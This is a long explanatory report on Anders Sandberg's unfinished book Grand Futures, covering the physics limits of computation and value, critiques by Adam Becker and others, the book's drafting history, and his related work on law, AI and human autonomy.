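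A civilization with a deadline would get far less than the full 10³⁰-fold gain, because its computers would heat themselves. Sandberg and colleagues considered one that uses up the matter of a supercluster, a vast group of galaxies, before protons decay in 10³³ years. Even if it radiated heat from a surface as large as the supercluster, it would run at 7.6 millionths of a degree above absolute zero. Their paper gives 10⁸⁰ erasures for this case, but the power and temperature it reports imply about 10⁹⁰, which is about 360,000 times as many as at the universe's current temperature. With no deadline, the civilization could work close to the universe's minimum temperature and reach 10¹¹⁵ erasures, but it would need 100 quadrillion years to shed the heat from each one.

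There is a more basic objection. Charles Bennett, who worked out how to compute reversibly in the 1970s, joined Robin Hanson and the physicist Jess Riedel to argue that nobody needs to wait. Bennett, Hanson and Riedel (2019), in *Comment on 'The aestivation hypothesis for resolving Fermi's paradox'*, pointed out that the entropy from an erasure doesn't have to go into the afterglow. It can go into anything that has not yet reached its maximum entropy. For example, an engine running between a hot object and a cold one can erase bits and put the entropy into the cold one until their temperatures are equal. The number of erasures available this way is

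N = (S_max − S)/(k ln 2)

where S is the present entropy of the two objects together and S_max is the most they could have with the same energy. The temperature of space doesn't appear in the formula, so a civilization gains nothing by putting these erasures off.

A civilization gains from waiting only once it controls all the matter it can reach and has run all of it down to a single temperature. The universe today is far from that state. Even in that state, a civilization could enclose some of the background radiation and put more entropy there, as long as it had matter left to build the enclosures. Bennett and colleagues add that the cooling of space is a reason to seize matter early. This fits Hanson's picture of expanding aliens much better than Sandberg's of sleeping ones.

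The reply removes the reason to sleep, which was central to the hypothesis, but not the large numbers. Bennett and colleagues agree that in their simple model, once all other resources are used up, the number of erasures left grows as the temperature of space falls. A civilization could therefore be active now and still get most of that gain later. Bennett and colleagues are unsure whether that gain would exist in a realistic model of the universe, where the radiation becomes extremely thin.

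### The upper limit of value

Computation is only a means to something else, and Sandberg has also asked how much value the universe could hold. The idea came to him at a conference, when the philosopher Will MacAskill remarked that economic growth must eventually end. Sandberg began calculating during the talk, and David Manheim, a researcher at the back of the room, joined in on Twitter. In the resulting paper, Sandberg and Manheim (2021), in *What Is the Upper Limit of Value?*, argue that the value at stake in any decision is finite. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

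1. A civilization can reach only a finite amount of matter and has only a finite time to use it.
2. A finite region with finite energy can hold only a finite amount of information.
3. Beings who value things are physical, so value is either a fact about the physical world or a judgement in a physical brain.
4. Value matters to a decision only when someone compares the options, and the comparison has to exist physically, in a brain or a computer.
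5. There are therefore only finitely many outcomes to compare, and the best can be only finitely better than the worst.

For the second premise they rely on a result by the physicist Jacob Bekenstein. A sphere of radius R that contains energy E can hold at most

I = 2πRE/(ħc ln 2)

bits, where ħ is the reduced Planck constant and c the speed of light. This gives roughly 10¹⁰⁶ bits for the Milky Way and 10¹²² for the reachable universe.

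Some people hold that one thing is infinitely better than another, for example that no number of blueberries is worth a banana. Sandberg and Manheim reply that finite numbers can express this preference. If the available matter could make at most M of any good, a blueberry can have a value of 1 and a banana a value of M + 1, so one banana is worth more than all the blueberries that could be made. A third good that outranks both needs a value of (M + 1)². Their paper gives M² + 1, which is slightly too small, but correcting it doesn't change the argument.

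They also argue that economic growth has to slow down. At 2% a year, the world economy would be 10⁸⁶⁰ times its present size in 100,000 years. Settlers can't travel faster than light, so the matter they control grows at most with the cube of time, and exponential growth eventually overtakes that. Even if people turned the whole mass of the Milky Way into more people, each producing 10¹⁰⁰ dollars of value a year, growth over the 100,000 years would average only about 0.3% a year.

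This part of the argument is weaker because it assumes a ceiling on how much value a kilogram of matter can carry. As Sandberg says, the worth of the *Mona Lisa* is in people's minds and has little to do with its atoms, so people might come to value the same world more and more. At 2% growth, value doubles every 35 years, and each doubling takes one more bit to write down, so the reachable universe wouldn't run out of bits for about 10¹²³ years. Growth will probably slow much sooner, since writing down a bigger number doesn't make anyone better off, but that is a judgement about value and doesn't follow from physics.

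The claim that value is finite also faces objections from infinite ethics, the study of what people should do if the universe contains infinite amounts of good and bad. In *Infinite Ethics*, Nick Bostrom considers a world with infinitely many people. If its total happiness is already infinite, no good deed can increase it, which is awkward for anyone who judges acts by the total. Sandberg and Manheim reply that only the difference an act makes should count, and that nobody can affect people who are too far away. The essay *On infinite ethics* suggests that we might affect them "acausally". If someone far away reasons exactly as you do, your choice in some sense settles theirs too. Sandberg and Manheim accept that this could make value infinite again, but they find it slightly perverse to base ethics on such theories.

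Unknown physics is a bigger problem. In the forum discussion *The Upper Limit of Value*, one commenter put the chance that physics allows infinities at more than 0.1%. Even a small chance of infinite value has infinite expected value, so it would outweigh every finite consideration. Sandberg and Manheim argue that if no possible evidence could ever convince you that an event had happened, the probability you gave it is irrelevant to your decisions. But this argument works only for inconceivably small probabilities, far smaller than 0.1%. They also reply that multiplying values by probabilities makes sense for bets that people can repeat or hedge, whereas the laws of physics are a single bet. That is reasonable, but it changes the rules for making decisions and doesn't show that value is finite.

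Their first premise has also become less secure. In 2021 they wrote that there was no evidence either way on whether dark energy changes over time, and now there is some. If it fades, settlers could keep collecting matter without limit until protons decayed. They can still claim that value is finite if physics is roughly as we think. Sandberg told 80,000 Hours that the result is "in some sense" trivial, and that readers who wanted a metaphysical limit might feel cheated.

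Sandberg is more disturbed by the question of whether people know what is valuable. In his account, the early universe was hot plasma with nothing of value in it. Then came life, which may have some value in itself, then creatures that could feel pleasure and pain, and much later creatures that cared about justice. He sees no reason for the series to stop with humans. In 100 million years our descendants might discover a kind of value that matters more than all the earlier ones together, and until then we may be like primordial slime that thinks photosynthesis is the best thing there is. Three past steps are weak evidence for a fourth, but if he is right, a civilization that rushed to fill the universe with the best thing it knew could lose most of the value the universe could have held.

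### Adam Becker's objections

Adam Becker, a science journalist with a doctorate in cosmology, disapproves of visions like these. In *More Everything Forever* (2025), he mainly criticizes technology billionaires such as Elon Musk and Jeff Bezos, who, according to Becker's publisher, Hachette, want trillions of people living in space. His best-known argument is that if energy use keeps growing at its present rate, people will need the output of every star in the observable universe in 3,700 years (quoted in the law professor Rebecca Tushnet's *What Happens to a Power Fantasy Deferred?*, 2026). Becker is responding to Bezos, who fears that civilization will stagnate if its energy use stops growing.

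The arithmetic is correct, and the book's figure fits growth of slightly more than 2% a year. Becker used 3% in an interview with Hendrix (2025), *Adam Becker Takes Aim at Silicon Valley Nonsense*. At that rate, it would take about 300 years for energy use to equal all the sunlight reaching Earth, about 1,000 to equal the Sun's whole output and under 3,000 to equal the light of all the stars. The speed of light would stop this growth well before that last point, because nobody can travel more than 3,000 light years in 3,000 years.

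Sandberg agrees, and he and Manheim made much the same argument four years before Becker's book came out. The argument counts against endless growth but not against a large, finite future. A civilization that stopped growing once it had captured the Sun's output would still have about 20 trillion times as much energy as people use today.

Becker has other objections that do apply to a large, finite future. He told Hendrix that treating the universe as a well of resources feels alien to him and misses much of what makes life meaningful. This is a disagreement about values, and several of Sandberg's eight good futures would satisfy someone who shares Becker's view. Becker also argues that humanity's worst problems are political, so more energy and better machines won't solve them. The future Sandberg describes begins after people have dealt with those problems, so he avoids this argument without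 answering it.

The philosopher David Thorstad, whom Becker cites, raises the objection most directly relevant to Sandberg's timescales. He finds it implausible that a civilization could keep its risk of destruction near zero for billions of years. Sandberg's own data on past civilizations support this concern. Sandberg's answer is to spread out so that survivors can resettle what others lose, but that depends on people getting far enough from Earth in time.

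Becker interviewed Sandberg in Oxford, according to *More Everything Forever: A New Book Critique of EA* (Del Río Rodríguez, 2025), a hostile summary of one chapter. Becker made much of the medallion Sandberg wears as a customer of cryonics, the freezing of bodies after death in the hope of reviving them later. In the same chapter, Becker dismisses schemes for harvesting the universe's energy as fantasy, but the summary mentions no discussion of the *Grand Futures* draft or its calculations.

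## Why the book is unfinished and where it stands

Sandberg appears to have shown the draft only to friends, interviewers and volunteer readers, so critics have had little chance to assess it. Everyone else has seen only parts of the project, through talks, podcasts, blog posts and a few papers.

Sandberg sketched the chapters in November 2016 and probably wrote the first one in 2017. By autumn 2020 he had enough material for a three-hour podcast, which its host, Gus Docker, announced on 6 October, according to the EA Forum's *Anders Sandberg* page. In September 2022, the Lifeboat Foundation's *Grand Futures* reposted the synopsis of a later conference talk. The synopsis describes a "project" to map the limits of advanced civilizations and doesn't mention a book. It recommends his paper with Manheim on the upper limit of value as background reading.

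The clearest reports on the state of the draft are from 2023. In an interview released that April, Sandberg told Hear This Idea that the core and the main argument were done. The manuscript had 1,400 pages, and he said he was "probably half done", meaning the work rather than the page count. He still had to fill gaps, fix spelling, check facts, get a publisher to agree and argue with an editor about the footnotes.

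That summer Rob Wiblin, who had read parts of the draft, told 80,000 Hours listeners that many sections were only partly written and that much of the analysis needed checking. He had also converted the manuscript to audio with text-to-speech software, and it ran to 33 hours at what he called a blistering pace.

Sandberg did not yet have an agreement with a publisher in 2023, and neither he nor any publisher appears to have announced a contract or publication date since. He has therefore missed no publicly known deadline.

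### Too much to cover

Sandberg drafted 1,400 pages in about six years. Wiblin thought the book was trying to answer almost every question that anyone could ask Sandberg, and he asked whether it needed to be less ambitious. Sandberg thought so. He had wanted to collect in one place everything that people can say with some rigour about the long-term future. Where knowledge runs out, he often lists all the possible cases, which he gives as one reason the book is so thick. He eventually realised that he had also written a very weird textbook of physics, chemistry and biology, with some anthropology and philosophy. The book grew this long even though his friends had talked him out of the first third at the start.

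He took heart from the fact that he was getting tired of it, since he no longer felt the need to add everything. There is a saying that artists never finish their projects and only abandon them, and Sandberg hoped to abandon his to an editor. He expects this editor to come at the footnotes with a chainsaw. He has a plan for the victims, a sequel called the *Book of Lost Footnotes*, which would include Alexander von Humboldt's parrots and the colours of frozen oxygen. (It is sky blue, and under pressure it turns orange, pink, red, black and finally metallic.)

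Sandberg's working habits probably make the book harder to finish. He told Hear This Idea that he admires people who pick the most important problem and break it into parts, but that he follows his curiosity and switches to something else when he gets tired. In early 2023 his other subjects included the governance of complex systems, the ethics of engineering volcanoes and why people in Myanmar consider pigeon with pumpkin a deadly combination. These habits must also be part of why the book has such range.

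Sandberg had the most trouble with chapters on subjects that other people had already studied. Economists have written about post-scarcity, and engineers about the future of manufacturing. NASA has published many volumes on life support and space habitats, which he has to read before he can write about settling the solar system. He also needs a section on sustainability, but he said the literature is so large that he had no time to read it. At that point, he said, he gets annoyed and jumps to another chapter to work out whether anyone could build a barrier that no particle can cross. It is much easier to write about a field with only two papers, because his chapter is in effect the third.

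The draft is therefore probably more complete on questions few others have studied than on those where experts could most easily check Sandberg's work. Wiblin pointed out that mistakes are more likely in a chapter on a question nobody else has considered, but he thought a wrong answer there could still be useful because it might provoke someone into correcting it. Sandberg liked this idea and imagines continuing to update the book in later editions.

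Cutting the near-term chapters would be one way to publish the rest sooner. When Wiblin asked Sandberg how he might shrink the book, Sandberg called these chapters his biggest problem but didn't say he would drop them. Two years later, he still described the post-scarcity chapter as one of the first in the book.

### Checking facts that keep changing

Sandberg knows he is writing about fields outside his own. He makes many claims about white dwarfs, the dense remnants of stars like the Sun, but he is not an astrophysicist. As a precaution, he compares several sources and uses only what is in all the textbooks. He has also pestered astronomers with questions about the atmospheres of extremely cold white dwarfs, and he hopes a group of astrophysicists will eventually check what he wrote.

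Sandberg said in 2023 that he would probably need a small army of fact-checkers. Volunteers were already reading the draft and sending comments. He valued these, but he had not found a good way to work them into the text and thought he needed a manager. More volunteers would have made this problem worse by sending him more comments.

The facts also change while Sandberg writes. He has left markers in the draft for figures such as the record speed for sending data through optical fibre, which he will fill in once he knows when the book is coming out. It is harder to leave gaps for larger changes. During the 80,000 Hours interview, laboratories were racing to test LK-99, a material whose discoverers thought it carried electricity without resistance at room temperature. Sandberg, who is interested in storing energy for trillions of years, gave the claim a 15% chance of being true, up from the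 day before. LK-99 turned out not to be a superconductor.

Sandberg said he was "living in fear" that somebody would discover what dark matter is, and gave this as one of his main reasons for wanting to finish quickly. The news since then has been about dark energy instead. In 2023 he said that measurements put w, dark energy's equation-of-state parameter, almost exactly at −1 and that most people assumed dark energy was constant. The DESI results have made that assumption less safe, so his chapters on how far civilization can spread may now also need answers for dark energy that changes over time.

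Sandberg's consolation is that a book about the very distant future dates more slowly than one about the next ten years. That is true of black holes, but the draft also covers what AI will do to the pace of science, and there the next ten years matter a great deal. He has tried various models of this and says they left him more confused. The difficulty shows up even in a very simple one. Let S be the amount of scientific knowledge. More knowledge helps people build more and better AI scientists, so suppose that research effort grows as S^a. Problems also get harder as the easy ones run out, so suppose that the effort needed for each advance grows as S^b. Leaving out constants, knowledge then grows at the rate

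dS/dt = S^(a − b)

If a − b is greater than 1, S reaches infinity in a finite time, which in practice would mean that science runs out of things to discover. If a − b is less than 1, growth is slower than exponential, and research could keep posthumans busy for a billion years. Sandberg argues that a and b are unrelated, because a depends on how useful science is for building scientists and b depends on how hard the universe is to understand. He says he doesn't know which outcome to expect.

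### The book that took its place

In July 2025, Sandberg told the Future of Life Institute that he had paused work on *Grand Futures* for so long because he needed to finish another book.

In the summer of 2023 Sandberg was already writing the book that became *Law, Liberty and Leviathan* with Cyril Holm, whom he described as a professor of jurisprudence at Stockholm University. He said he had been dragged into it "because I'm rather stupid". The 80,000 Hours transcript gives the working title as *Surf's Up*, probably a mishearing of *Serf's up*, a pun on serfdom and the title of a Sandberg seminar (2023) that the Institute for Futures Studies posted that October. The new title was in use by 2025, with a subtitle about human autonomy in an age of AI and existential risk.

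The Leviathan comes from the seventeenth-century philosopher Thomas Hobbes, who argued that people need a sovereign strong enough to keep the peace. Nick Bostrom's modern version is the "singleton", a single decision-maker with the highest authority in the world, able to solve coordination problems and enforce the solutions. It might prevent wars and other disasters that nobody wants but that no one can stop alone.

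In the seminar abstract, Sandberg argues that law already does part of this job by making other people's behaviour regular enough for cooperation to be worthwhile. No single person could work out how millions of strangers should deal with one another, so societies leave much of that thinking to laws, markets and even queues. He calls law a "natural intelligence singleton" and means it as more than a metaphor.

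In *Law, Liberty and Leviathan*, a recorded talk with the same title as the book, Sandberg suggests that if institutions can do some of people's thinking for them, software should be able to do it too. Once AI does it better, human freedom may no longer be needed to produce wealth. The abstract for a related Stockholm University research project, *Law, Singletons, and Leviathan*, explains why this matters to lawyers. In a free market, people pursue their own goals, and their separate choices add up to an efficient result. The law protects their freedom to make those choices. If a computer could produce more without them, liberty could no longer be defended by its economic results. One question for the project is whether society should then discard values such as dignity and equality before the law, a conclusion the abstract calls "seemingly unattractive".

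Systems that no longer depend on people could gradually take power away from them without anyone planning it, or people could hand over their autonomy because it is the rational thing to do. Sandberg calls the second possibility "the serfdom conclusion".

The second route depends on why people value freedom. Someone who values it only for the prosperity it brings has little argument against a machine that brings more prosperity. People who value freedom for its own sake can accept a poorer society in exchange, though perhaps not one too poor to protect itself from other societies. Sandberg is looking for arrangements that keep most of the benefits of better coordination and still leave people with lives worth living.

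Sandberg's book with Holm is about what might go wrong while humanity learns to coordinate, which is close to the subject he cut from *Grand Futures* at the beginning. *Grand Futures* assumes that humanity has already learned to coordinate. He told the Future of Life Institute that the book with Holm felt "a bit urgent".

He described it then as a "lightweight 600 page volume" and talked as if he had finished the main work on it. It is unclear whether it has a publisher or a release date. He has presented its argument in talks, including one in the United States in 2025, according to the Foresight Institute's *Anders Sandberg* page.

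### The end of FHI

FHI closed on 16 April 2024, while *Grand Futures* was on hold. In the institute's final report, Sandberg wrote that the bureaucracy of Oxford's Faculty of Philosophy had gradually suffocated FHI. The faculty had frozen the institute's fundraising and hiring in 2020, and in late 2023 it decided not to renew the remaining contracts. The university acknowledged the institute's contribution and said it regularly considers how best to organise its research.

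The dates don't fit well with FHI's closure being the reason the book is unfinished. Sandberg told the Future of Life Institute that he had started on something else in 2023, before FHI closed. He was also already working with the Institute for Futures Studies in Stockholm, which listed him as a researcher in October 2023, when he still held his Oxford post. The Mimir Center, where he works now, is part of the same institute. Losing FHI may still have slowed him down, but he didn't mention it when he explained the pause.

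He also kept speaking about the subject, giving a talk called *The Path to Grand Futures @ Vision Weekend Europe 2024* at a Foresight Institute gathering later in 2024.

### Starting again, with AI

In the July 2025 interview, Sandberg told Gus Docker that the manuscript had been resting on his sofa and that he was now "rebooting" it. Docker had recorded a three-hour podcast with him almost five years earlier and still remembered the page count as 1,400. Sandberg had been collecting references during the pause. He thought writing the other book had made him a better writer, and he now had many more people to help check whether his claims were correct or at least plausible.

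AI had also become more useful. When Sandberg tried GPT in 2023, he asked it to finish a section on what kind of atmosphere humans can breathe. It gave numbers without references, and checking them led him down what he called a very deep rabbit hole about the lowest and highest oxygen levels people can survive. He learned something, but GPT saved him no time on the paragraph. He found it good at writing chapter introductions and endings, where the exact truth of each sentence matters less.

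In July 2025, Sandberg said that AI had gone from "not useful at all" to "actually helpful" within a few months. He could describe a vague area of research, and the AI would find its name and the main papers for him to start reading. He still didn't trust all the results, but the AI helped where he most needed it, because finding his way into other people's literature had slowed the near-term chapters.

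Sandberg replied "That is the fear" when Wiblin suggested in 2023 that GPT-6 might be an amazing research assistant and help him finish the book if he waited another year or two.

Much of *Grand Futures* consists of calculations in standard physics that only Sandberg has done, and checking them had seemed to require many people. An AI reliable enough at physics could do some of the checking, such as confirming the mass of a heat-carrying loop of hydrogen around a star. Sandberg would still have to decide whether the loop belongs in the book, and in 2023 such decisions were delaying him at least as much as the calculations.

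He doesn't appear to have said publicly whether he now uses AI for such checks, or how far the restart has got. In September 2026 he was still at the Institute for Futures Studies and discussed AI on the Swedish security podcast IT-säkerhetspodden, in *Anders Sandberg om allt du behöver veta om AI 2026* (2026). He also still speaks on the larger subject. The Foresight Institute lists a 2026 talk in Britain on how fast people could build a Dyson sphere. In 2023 he said it would take decades, plus perhaps 400 years for the environmental impact statement.
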